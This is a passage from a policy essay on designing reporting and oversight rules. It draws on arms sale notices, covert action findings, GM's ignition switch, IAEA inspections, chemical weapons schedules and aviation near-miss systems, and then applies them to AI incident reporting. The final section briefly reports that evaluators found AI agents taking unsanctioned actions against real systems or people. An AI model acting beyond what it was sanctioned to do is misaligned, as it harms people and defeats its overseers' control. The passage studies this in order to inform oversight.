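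Both claims could be right, as with the UN's arms register. A few very large plants account for most of the pounds, but people who live beside a small plant want to know about that plant. Congress sided with the residents in March 2009, when an appropriations act cancelled the change, and EPA restored the 500-pound limit the following month.

The inventory handles small items better than the arms law in one respect. It adds up a whole year's use of a chemical before applying the threshold, so a plant can't avoid reporting by handling the chemical in small batches. But it does this separately for each facility. Suppose ten plants around a town each release 1,900 pounds of the same solvent in a year. Together they release 19,000 pounds, but under the 2006 rule none of them would have had to give a figure, as long as each plant's total waste stayed within 5,000 pounds.

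### Counting small items together

The most direct remedy is to add transactions up. If a country outside the allied group buys $3 million of major defense equipment every month, it spends $36 million in a year, but Congress gets no notice because no single purchase reaches the $14 million threshold. If the rule added up purchases from January, the fifth would bring the total to $15 million, and Congress would get notice in May.

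The drafter then has to define which purchases are added together to reach the threshold. If the rule combines everything a country buys, from boots to bomb guidance kits, a large customer would trigger a notice every few days, and the notices would reveal little. If it combines only identical parts, a buyer can stay below the threshold by ordering a weapon's components separately. Combining all parts for the same weapon system seems a reasonable middle course. Counting purchases over a rolling twelve months prevents a buyer from avoiding notice by placing one order in December and another a few weeks later, which is possible when the total returns to zero each January.

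The Arms Export Control Act already links some transactions over time. For ten years after notifying Congress of a sale, the administration must report any upgrade to the technology or capability of the goods before delivery. If the upgrade is large enough, it needs a new notice, as a separate sale would. These requirements apply only if Congress received notice of the original sale.

The 4,221 transfers give a rough idea of the workload. Abramson (2020), in *Inspector General Reviews U.S. Arms Sales*, dates the end of the inspectors' period to late 2019, so it lasted almost three years. For Saudi Arabia and the UAE together, the alternatives would have produced about this many reports:

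| Rule | Reports | Could Congress object in advance? |
|---|---:|---|
| Notice of every transfer | 4,221 | Yes |
| Notice each time the running total grows by $14 million | 800 | Only to the transfer that completes each $14 million |
| Notice each time the running total grows by $50 million | 224 | Only to the transfer that completes each $50 million |
| Quarterly total for each buyer | 24 | No |

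The two middle figures are $11.2 billion divided by each amount. They treat all the goods as one category. Keeping a separate total for each weapon system would produce somewhat fewer notices, because many totals would stop short of the next step.

Requiring notice of every transfer would be too much. Transfers to just two buyers would require about 120 notices a month, while the Stimson Center counted 117 for the whole world in all of 2025. Its count leaves out commercial sales, so the comparison is loose. Each notice would also bring a 30-day wait, which is hard to justify for a $50,000 aircraft part. Members of Congress and their staff would probably stop reading most of the notices, and Congress might end up knowing less about the large sales too.

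Quarterly totals are the easiest remedy because the department already has the data. The inspectors took their figures from its records in an eight-week review. The Act already requires quarterly reports on sales after the fact, and it would be useful to add a separate count and value for transfers below the threshold, with a note of the weapons they were for. Congress could not stop a transfer that had already gone ahead, but it could see $11.2 billion building up and ask for advance notice of the next transfers. The short form in the Toxics Release Inventory works in a similar way. It costs a firm little, and the public at least learns that the chemical is there.

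### Lower thresholds for sensitive cases

A drafter can also set a lower threshold for substances that are dangerous in small amounts. EPA did this for the Toxics Release Inventory in 1999, with chemicals that persist in the environment and accumulate in living things. It set the threshold at 10 pounds for mercury and a tenth of a gram for dioxins, instead of thousands of pounds. Small amounts of these chemicals add up to a hazard over many years, and a threshold suited to ordinary solvents would miss them.

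The arms law sets higher reporting thresholds for sales to allies, but it doesn't set lower ones for any buyer. It could do so for a country at war, or for one whose purchases are already under a hold. However, a government listed as a sensitive buyer will take offence, and the State Department will have to defend every name on the list. Lowering the threshold automatically when a member of Congress places a hold would avoid the need for a list, but it would also give each member more power over sales than the law does now.

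The Act sets a lower threshold for firearms, $1 million, which makes sense because a rifle costs far less than a fighter jet. The Trace, a news outlet, reports that government auditors found 17 firearms deals above that threshold that the State Department had failed to notify Congress about. In January 2020, the government moved some firearms from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. The Congressional Research Service notes that Commerce must notify Congress before it issues certain licences for semiautomatic firearms, but only if they are worth $4 million or more. The move therefore quadrupled the threshold for those weapons, although the figure in the Act stayed the same.

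## Deciding who classifies an activity

When oversight of some guns moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, a different reporting rule applied to them, although the guns had not changed. Relabelling an activity can also change which rule applies, and the party that has to report usually chooses the label. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a developer can decide that its own system is not high-risk.

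In the worked example, misclassification hid only 36 of the 1,000 events from the overseer, fewer than any other test did. But the example treated those 36 as typical. Serious events are often the most expensive to report, so firms have more reason to misclassify them, and 36 missing reports of serious events could matter a great deal.

It is hard to avoid letting the firm or agency classify its own activities, because it learns the facts first and an overseer would have to review every activity to classify them all. The drafter of a reporting rule therefore has to work out how someone else can check the classifications.

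### Covert action and the military exception

An American president may not authorise a covert action without a finding, a written decision that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only eight congressional leaders. If he gives no prior notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why.

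The law defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. It excludes several kinds of activity, including "traditional diplomatic or military activities or routine support to such activities", but does not define any of those terms.

The definition and the exception both date from 1991. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration had used money from arms sales to Iran to support rebels in Nicaragua without telling Congress. A Justice Department lawyer then argued that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify the committees. Congress responded by requiring written findings, banning retroactive ones, and defining covert action in statute for the first time. In their conference report (posted online by the U.S. Congress, 2024), negotiators from the two houses wrote that they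 did not intend the definition to exclude anything previously understood to be covert action.

The test for the military exception appears in that report, not in the statute. An activity passes if it meets three conditions:

- Military personnel carry it out under the direction and control of a US military commander.
- It precedes and relates to hostilities involving US forces, which are either under way or anticipated. Hostilities count as anticipated only once the top national command has approved both the activity and the planning for them.
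- The US role in the operation as a whole is apparent, or the government will acknowledge it.

The activity itself can stay secret. Suppose soldiers secretly disable a radar station before an air campaign that the United States will acknowledge. The president needs no finding for that, but might need one if the CIA secretly helped the soldiers. The same troops can also take part in covert action. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) cites a former CIA deputy director who described the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a covert action under a military chain of command.

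The executive branch applies this test to its own activities and controls some of the facts the test depends on. For instance, it decides when to approve planning for hostilities and whether to acknowledge an operation.

The main disagreement concerns work done long before any fighting, such as scouting a target or building infrastructure nearby. The Pentagon calls this "operational preparation of the environment". In 1990 the Senate Intelligence Committee said that secretly recruiting or training foreigners to help with a possible American operation went beyond routine support and needed a finding. The Pentagon instead counts such recruiting as preparation, and therefore as a traditional military activity.

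In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee complained that the Pentagon applied the preparation label wherever "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist". The committee saw no clear guidelines for these decisions, which officials made case by case. It made much the same complaint in 2016 and urged the department to err on the side of including too much.

Doubt about how to classify an operation can also stop ones that Congress would have accepted. In 2018 congressional negotiators said that the Pentagon had been proposing only cyber operations that it could conduct openly, because officials could not agree whether secret ones counted as covert action. Congress settled the question by classifying clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, even where no hostilities are taking place. This also exempted the whole category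 from the requirement for a presidential finding.

### Which committee gets which report

Congress separately requires notice of some military activities that need no finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes the requirements as they stood in July 2023. The defense committees in the table are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each house.

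| Activity | Who hears of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Normally before it begins |
| Sensitive military operation: killing or capturing a particular person, self-defence or defence of partners, or freeing a captive | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | Defense committees | Within 48 hours afterwards |
| All offensive and significant defensive military cyber operations | Defense committees | Quarterly briefing |
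| Clandestine preparation, up to $15 million in total | Defense committees | Quarterly briefing |
| Counterterrorism operations other than covert action | Defense committees | Monthly briefing |

When an operation is labeled military, Congress usually learns of it after it happens rather than before, and different members are told. Both houses reserve some intelligence committee seats for members of the defense committees, which helps. But these few members can't do the work of a whole committee, and they may not know which of their colleagues have been told what. Anyone who drafts reporting rules for military AI will also have to deal with this division between committees.

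For intelligence activities other than covert action, the agency concerned decides which ones are significant enough to report. It then generally has 14 days to notify Congress. As with EASA's aviation deadline, the 14-day period never begins if nobody makes that decision.

### The ambush in Niger

On 4 October 2017, militants killed four American soldiers in an ambush near Tongo Tongo, in western Niger. Senator Lindsey Graham, a member of the Armed Services Committee, said, "I didn't know there was 1,000 troops in Niger." Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had not known of the large deployment either, according to Arab News' *US senators seek answers on US presence in Niger after ambush* (2017). The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) published an official figure of about 800.

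The Pentagon answered that it kept Congress regularly informed. The White House said it had notified congressional leaders in June about 965 troops in Niger and Cameroon, Gant News reported. Good evidence supports this. *Working Case Study* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces the notices back to February 2013, and the last one before the ambush reported 645 troops in Niger. Pentagon staff also told CNAS that members of Congress and their aides often missed briefings. Even so, General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, acknowledged poor communication with Congress and promised to "double" the effort, according to Business Insider.

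The dispute was over whether the deployment was a combat mission; nobody claimed it was a covert action. The Pentagon had classified it as a non-combat mission in which American troops would train and advise local forces and accompany them on operations, but stay back from the fighting. On that view, it needed no authorisation for the use of force, and the Pentagon did not brief Congress on it as combat. Months after the ambush, an official report required by Congress placed both the attack and the American response under the 2001 law authorising force after the September 11 attacks.

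Classification also went wrong inside the military. The soldiers' first written plan for their mission was inaccurate, so the wrong level of command approved it. If a unit misdescribes its mission to its superiors, they may pass the error on to Congress in good faith.

Members of Congress therefore knew how many troops there were but had little sense of the danger. The general in charge of American forces in Africa had told them months earlier that he lacked medical evacuation and surveillance resources, which would have been a better warning than the label "non-combat". Reporting rules could require notices to state such facts, including whether troops go on operations with local forces and how long a wounded soldier would wait for a doctor.

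After the ambush, Congress tightened the notice requirements for sensitive military operations. As the table shows, the requirements now cover self-defence and the defence of partners, so a similar ambush outside a declared war zone would probably require written notice within 48 hours.

### General Motors' ignition switch

American carmakers must recall vehicles with a safety defect, but they don't have to recall them for an inconvenience. In the early 2000s General Motors (GM) began selling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. The engine then shut down, and the driver lost power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM did not start recalling the cars until February 2014. It recalled 8.7 million in the United States, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

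GM commissioned the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. He concluded that staff had treated the fault as a "customer convenience" issue (quoted in GM Authority, 2014). They reasoned that a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road, but did not realise that the airbags would no longer work.

The wrong label delayed the repair as well as the report, because GM used the same classification to set its own priorities. "Once so defined, the switch problem received less attention," Valukas wrote, as quoted in MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Staff then weighed the cost of a fix, which would have been irrelevant for a safety defect. According to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), engineers had identified two possible "Best Solutions" by March 2005, but neither improved the switch itself.

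GM changed its wording too. In February 2005 it sent dealers, but not consumers, a notice that mentioned a possible "stall" and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key chains. A draft of a later service bulletin also used the word. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that GM removed it from the version it sent to dealers and the regulator in December 2005, and that employees routinely avoided words that might attract the regulator's attention.

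People still disagree about how innocent the mistake was. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, argues in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that GM knew stalling was a safety defect because it had lost a court case on that point. In a letter, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) dates the ruling to 1976. The group also counts more than 300 safety recalls for stalling. This is strong evidence that the company should have known, but it doesn't prove that each engineer did. The word missing from the bulletin is harder to explain as ignorance, since somebody had written it in the draft.

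### Twenty-four codes for 15,000 parts

A law passed in 2000 also requires carmakers to send the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), data that might give early warning of a defect. Every quarter they count complaints, warranty claims and similar records under codes for parts of the vehicle or conditions such as fire. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found 24 codes for vehicles that may contain more than 15,000 components.

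The small number of codes matters mainly because carmakers don't all use them in the same way. NHTSA staff told the auditors that a carmaker could file a faulty airbag component inside a seat under airbags, seats or the electrical system. Suppose that 90 drivers report this fault in one quarter, and that the regulator looks closely at any code with at least 50 reports for the same model. The regulator will look closely if the carmaker files all 90 under airbags, but not if it spreads them evenly over the three codes, because each code will then have only 30. The faulty ignition switch left even more room for interpretation, because it affected the engine, steering, brakes and airbags at once.

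Adding codes could spread reports of the same fault even more widely, since each new code is another place to file them. Worked examples of how to classify common faults would help more. NHTSA analysts didn't provide any, even when a carmaker asked for help. Staff told the auditors that more guidance would require a new rule. The agency's investigative chiefs considered the resulting counts of little use.

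NHTSA also did little to check the reports it received. Its director of defects investigation said the office relied on the "honor system". The agency had the power to inspect carmakers' records but had never used it. Its requests for the documents behind the figures fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four in 2010–2014. Staff said some companies wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

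Better labels would not have been enough in GM's case. NHTSA received information about the ignition switch as early as 2003. Some of it described the problem specifically, but some was vague or inconsistently categorised. In June 2007 GM gave the agency a state trooper's report on a fatal crash, which identified the switch as a possible reason the airbags had not deployed. Two staff members reviewed the report, but neither recorded the connection.

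### Ways to check a label

Drafters can sometimes write a rule so that classification doesn't matter. Carmakers must report every claim of death or injury, even if the component involved has no reporting code. The Center for Auto Safety says GM reported 2,004 such claims on the recalled vehicles through 2013. A death is harder to reclassify than a stall, but a rule based on deaths works only after someone has died, and it doesn't guarantee honest or competent reporting. One carmaker left out about 1,700 death and injury claims and disclosed this itself in October 2014, more than two years after NHTSA staff asked about inconsistencies.

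For events that still need a judgement, the law can require written reasons for not reporting. Similarly, under the covert action statute, a president who shows a finding only to the congressional leaders must give them written reasons. Within 180 days he must either open the finding to the full committees or justify the restriction again. Meanwhile, the other committee members are told that the finding exists and given a general description of it. But these rules apply only after the president has classified something as covert action. The committees most need an explanation when the Pentagon calls an operation a traditional military activity, and the statute doesn't require one in that case.

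Written reasons help most when someone outside the team reads them. GM's engineers reasoned that a driver could steer a stalled car to safety, but an airbag specialist might have seen at once what was wrong with that. The overseer should also have to put its reasons in writing. NHTSA considered investigating the airbag failures in November 2007 and decided against it, but did not record why.

The next step is a register of exempted cases, which lists everything the firm or agency considered reporting but decided not to. Each entry needs the facts, the closest category and the name of the person who decided. For secret operations, the register can be classified and open only to cleared committee staff. Entries have to describe what happened in plain words, because a reader would not learn of a fire from an entry that says "strange odor". For example, the regulator received GM's December 2005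 bulletin about the ignition switch, but the bulletin left out the word "stall".

A register also gives an outside auditor something to sample. If a share *p* of the entries is wrong, and the register is long, an auditor who reads *n* entries at random will find at least one error with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a random sample of 60 entries, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding an error if 5% of the labels are wrong, but only about 45% if 1% are wrong. If just one case in a register of 2,000 is dangerous, the sample has a 3% chance of including it. Random checks can therefore measure how carefully a firm classifies, but they will probably miss a rare danger like the ignition switch defect. The auditor should also search the whole register for words such as "stall" and read every case that involves an injury.

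NHTSA had 13 people to collect and screen all its safety data, so it could hardly have audited every carmaker's labels itself. After the 1,700 missing claims came to light, it required the company to hand over the documents behind its third-party audits. This costs the agency less than doing the audits, but an auditor hired and paid by the carmaker has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the carmaker.

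Penalties for wrong labels work best against deliberate concealment. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for intentionally hiding information about defects from NHTSA, according to testimony by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. But even a penalty that large deters a firm only if it thinks it is likely enough to be caught. If reporting a defect would cost a company $100 million, the risk of a $1.2 billion penalty outweighs the saving from hiding it only when the chance of detection is above about 8%. A regulator that never inspects records may well have a lower chance of detecting the defect.

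A heavy penalty for every wrong label wouldn't stop engineers from misjudging a stall if they don't know that the airbags have switched off, and firms afraid of honest mistakes would report everything or write less down. It makes more sense to punish a firm for hiding facts, leaving cases off the register or ignoring an auditor's correction. A firm that makes an honest mistake should be able to correct it without a fine if it recorded the facts fully at the time.

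## Finding what the list leaves out, and what that costs

A register of exempted cases helps an auditor only if someone records the case. A government or firm that wants to hide an activity will keep it out of the register, and an honest firm may never notice that it had anything to record. To find such activity, an overseer has to look in places that nobody reported or ask for information that isn't on any list. Both take considerable resources, and asking for unlisted information can bring in more reports than anyone can read.

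### Undeclared nuclear work in Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each country signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, declares its nuclear material, and lets inspectors check that none has gone missing. Iraq had such an agreement in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had also been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of that work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

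The agreement was broad enough to cover much of what Iraq hid. The standard text, which dates from the early 1970s, applies to all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, so Iraq broke its agreement by concealing uranium. The text also allows the IAEA to make a special inspection, which can go beyond the usual places, if it thinks a government's information is inadequate. In practice, inspectors measured declared material at agreed points in declared plants. They knew little about anything else, so the right to special inspections wasn't much use because the IAEA couldn't tell which buildings to inspect.

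Other work in a weapons programme fell outside the agreement altogether. A workshop could make parts for enrichment machines, and scientists could study how to enrich uranium, without handling any nuclear material. The government did not have to declare either activity.

The IAEA soon tried to use its power of special inspection in North Korea. In 1992 it analysed samples from the country's declared plutonium plant, and the results did not fit the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated. American satellite images also showed two sites that looked like concealed waste stores. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the NPT. Unlike in Iraq, the inspectors knew where to look, but they could not compel the government to let them in.

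### What the Additional Protocol added

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a country can sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. According to *Additional Protocol* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2021), the protocol aims to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones, and to give a fuller picture of a country's whole nuclear programme.

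Besides its nuclear material, a country with a protocol has to declare its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. The longer list makes lying harder. A secret enrichment plant needs thousands of precisely made parts, so a government that hides the plant also has to hide the factory that makes them, or explain where the factory's products went.

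The protocol also lets inspectors go to more places. They can visit any part of a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there. To settle a question about undeclared work, they can also take environmental samples at places the government has never declared. An inspector wipes surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which can show whether somebody has enriched uranium and how far. The protocol does not let inspectors check every declaration as a matter of routine, so they need a reason to visit.

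That reason often comes from outside sources, such as satellite images, trade records, scientific papers or intelligence from other governments. In August 2002, for example, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran's arrangements with the IAEA at the time required it to send the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iran could argue that no report was due yet. The plant belonged to a listed category, but the deadline came so late that Iran could have finished most of the construction before reporting it.

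Looking for undeclared work takes a lot of equipment and staff. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, took nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. That averages about 16 verifications and five samples per state, although countries with large nuclear industries presumably get far more. Once the IAEA is satisfied that a country has no undeclared programme, it can inspect the declared plants there less often, which offsets some of this effort.

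### Gaps in nuclear inspection

The IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the other six are nuclear-armed states, which accept inspections on only part of their nuclear industry. Guinea and Somalia brought both instruments into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which takes the 138 to at least 140. (The IAEA dates Somalia's agreement to 10 April.)

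At the end of 2024, 47 states, a quarter of all those without nuclear weapons, had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Some have been close to joining for a long time. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that the agency's board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

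The protocol affects what the agency can conclude about a country. With a safeguards agreement alone, it can say that the *declared* material stayed in peaceful use. If a protocol is also in force, it may eventually say the same of *all* nuclear material, which it calls the broader conclusion. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 states in 2024. The European Union gave the same total in June 2026 and said the agency was still evaluating another 63 states that have both a safeguards agreement and a protocol. So the agency can conclude that there is no undeclared work in only about two in five of the states without nuclear weapons. It doesn't necessarily suspect the others, and often just lacks enough information to reach a conclusion.

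Some governments object to making the protocol compulsory. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil opposes treating a voluntary measure as the standard for inspections, while South Africa wants every country to adopt the protocol but accepts that it is voluntary. Brazil has a fair legal point, since the NPT does not mention the protocol. But because the protocol is voluntary, the countries most reluctant to be inspected can refuse the wider inspections without breaking any rule.

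A planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would adopt only part of the protocol. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says the text allows inspections at two hours' notice when inspectors are already on a site and 24 hours' notice otherwise. Those are the protocol's own notice periods, but they would apply only at declared sites. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the arrangement "very satisfactory". Hiding something at a declared plant, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha, would become harder, but inspectors would gain no new right to visit an undeclared one.

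A reporting threshold produced another gap. A country with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which originally suspended most reports and inspections. The IAEA therefore had to take the government's word that it was below the threshold. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency's board called the original text a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter one, but 15 states still had the old version at the end of 2024. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about those states, so it at least doesn't treat missing information as a good result.

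Iran shows how much depends on continued access. It applied the Additional Protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in 2021 after the United States had left the deal. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for nuclear material and activities at three undeclared places, which the agency linked to a structured nuclear programme in the years up to the early 2000s. The agency had found out about the sites but could not finish its inquiry. By June 2026, according to the European Union, it also could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium, which Iran had declared. A longer list would not help with this. Outside observation helps somewhat. In North Korea, where inspectors have had no access since 2009, satellite images have shown a new extension to an enrichment plant, but they reveal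 much less about how much uranium the machines inside produce.

### A chemical ban that goes beyond its lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses lists to decide what countries must report, but its ban covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical is lawful only if it is meant for a peaceful or otherwise permitted purpose, such as testing gas masks, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

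Chlorine shows why the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention needed a ban that also covers unlisted chemicals. Water companies use chlorine to kill bacteria, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. Putting it in a bomb is illegal even though it is on none of the convention's lists. Listing it would produce reports about an enormous amount of ordinary industry.

The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules for reporting. Governments send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and these also cover some plants that make chemicals not on any schedule.

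| Category | Examples | Main threshold for a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents with little peaceful use | Sarin, VX, sulphur mustard | Almost any production, except under 100 grams a year in a laboratory for research or medicine |
| Schedule 2: dangerous chemicals with limited industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | From 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
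| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes a year across a site, or 30 tonnes in one plant if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

The last row covers plants mainly for what they could make. A pesticide plant that handles phosphorus compounds might be able to switch to nerve agents, so the OPCW wants to know where it is, even if all its current products are harmless. The declaration gives the plant's main activities and a broad range for its output, without a full account of each product, and inspectors visit only a random selection of these plants, so the burden on any one company is small. A similar category in the American chemical accident programme, defined by the size of the explosion a site could cause, might have brought West Fertilizer's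 ammonium nitrate to the regulator's notice.

A member state that suspects another can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The accused government can't refuse, though it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. A three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection, but only within 12 hours. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Making an accusation does the accuser serious diplomatic harm, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses it. An overseer that depends on its members to start an inquiry may wait a long time, so it is better if its own staff can start one.

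In March 2018, someone used a Novichok nerve agent to poison the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents decades earlier, but none of the schedules named them. The attack was still illegal because the ban depends on a chemical's purpose. But a government could hold a small amount of such an agent without the special limits and declarations that apply to sarin.

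In November 2019, the convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, through one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, a little over two years after the poisoning. They were the first additions to the schedules since the convention began. Governments had some reason for the delay, because listing an agent also publishes part of its chemistry. A law can avoid this by describing a broad family of substances or by keeping a technical annex confidential, although it is unfair to punish a company for breaking a rule it can't read.

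Listing Novichok agents would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack. A state that plans to poison someone in secret won't declare the poison. Because the ban covers chemicals by purpose, no state could use the excuse that the agent was unlisted. That matters for blame and sanctions, but it doesn't help inspectors find the poison.

### Twenty-five million bank reports

American banks have both a numerical rule and something close to a catch-all duty. They must report cash transactions above $10,000, adding together what one customer pays in or takes out on the same day. They must also report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that it involves crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. In fiscal year 2023, banks and other financial firms sent the Treasury's financial crimes unit about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity.

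Reading all 25.4 million reports at five minutes each would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 1,000 people. Police instead mostly search the database for a name or an account. The Government Accountability Office reported in December 2024 that law enforcement had accessed only about one in twenty of the cash reports filed over the previous decade.

The other nineteen may still have value, because nobody knows in advance which customer will turn out to be a money launderer. A report from 2018 may become useful in 2026, and computers can search reports that no person reads. But the threshold has stayed at $10,000 since the early 1970s, while prices have risen roughly eightfold. The Government Accountability Office estimated that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by around 90%. Inflation has also increased the number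 of arms sales notices Congress receives, but the few extra notices do little harm.

Banks also have a reason to report too much. A bank that misses a criminal's transaction may pay a heavy penalty, while an unnecessary report costs it only the paperwork, so a nervous compliance officer would sensibly send the report. A regulator can reduce over-reporting by telling banks which reports helped and by not punishing a reasonable decision not to report, provided the bank recorded its reasons.

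The harm from too many reports depends on how the overseer uses them. Suppose an agency can read 5,000 reports a year. Under a narrow rule it receives 4,000, of which 80 describe something important, and it finds all 80. Under a wide rule it receives 40,000, of which 200 are important. If it picks its reading at random, it will find on average

$$200 \times \frac{5{,}000}{40{,}000} = 25.$$

The agency now holds 120 more of the important reports but reads only 25 of them, down from 80. Software that makes an important report three times as likely to be picked would raise that to about 75, which is still below 80. Wider reporting helps in this example only if the sorting improves further or the agency hires more readers. A legislature that widens a reporting duty should therefore fund the agency to read the reports, and the agency should publish how many of each kind it used, so that the legislature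 can stop requiring the kinds that aren't useful.

### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began soon afterwards.

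If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation in another way. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations don't qualify. This policy lets some careless pilots escape punishment, but the regulator accepts that because it would otherwise never hear of most of these mistakes, and it can still punish the serious ones.

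The system's two million reports average roughly 42,000 a year, few enough for NASA's analysts to read. Financial firms send the Treasury about 600 times as many. Wei and Heim found that the system has revealed hazards that no other source had. But volunteers choose what to report, so the totals can't show how common a mistake is. If reports of runway errors double, pilots may be making more errors or may have become more willing to admit them.

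Other channels fill in what pilots leave out. The regulator has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including mechanics, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. Wei and Heim cite a study of airliner collisions with birds and other wildlife, which estimated that the regulator's systems captured 91% of them. Most reports came from one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had sent.

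Few companies joined the rail version, and some of those later left because they thought it did not work. Wei and Heim attribute aviation's success partly to the regulator involving the industry early and partly to legal protection. A protected channel also needs analysts who send back useful warnings, because people stop reporting when they get no response.

### Wider reporting for AI

AI developers already see events that can be studied before a disaster happens. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. An event like this may cause little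 damage and still show that the barriers around a test don't work.

Few countries have a regular way to share such findings. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for near misses in AI, although older high-risk industries collect them routinely.

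Near misses are worth collecting when serious harm is too rare to learn from and the weakness behind a near miss could cause serious harm next time. Both seem true of advanced AI. The difficulty is the number of reports, since Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If firms reported 300 near misses for each of the 144 events that reached the overseer in the worked example, the overseer would receive about 43,000 more reports. NASA's system handles roughly that many in an average year, but a new AI office with a few dozen staff could not.

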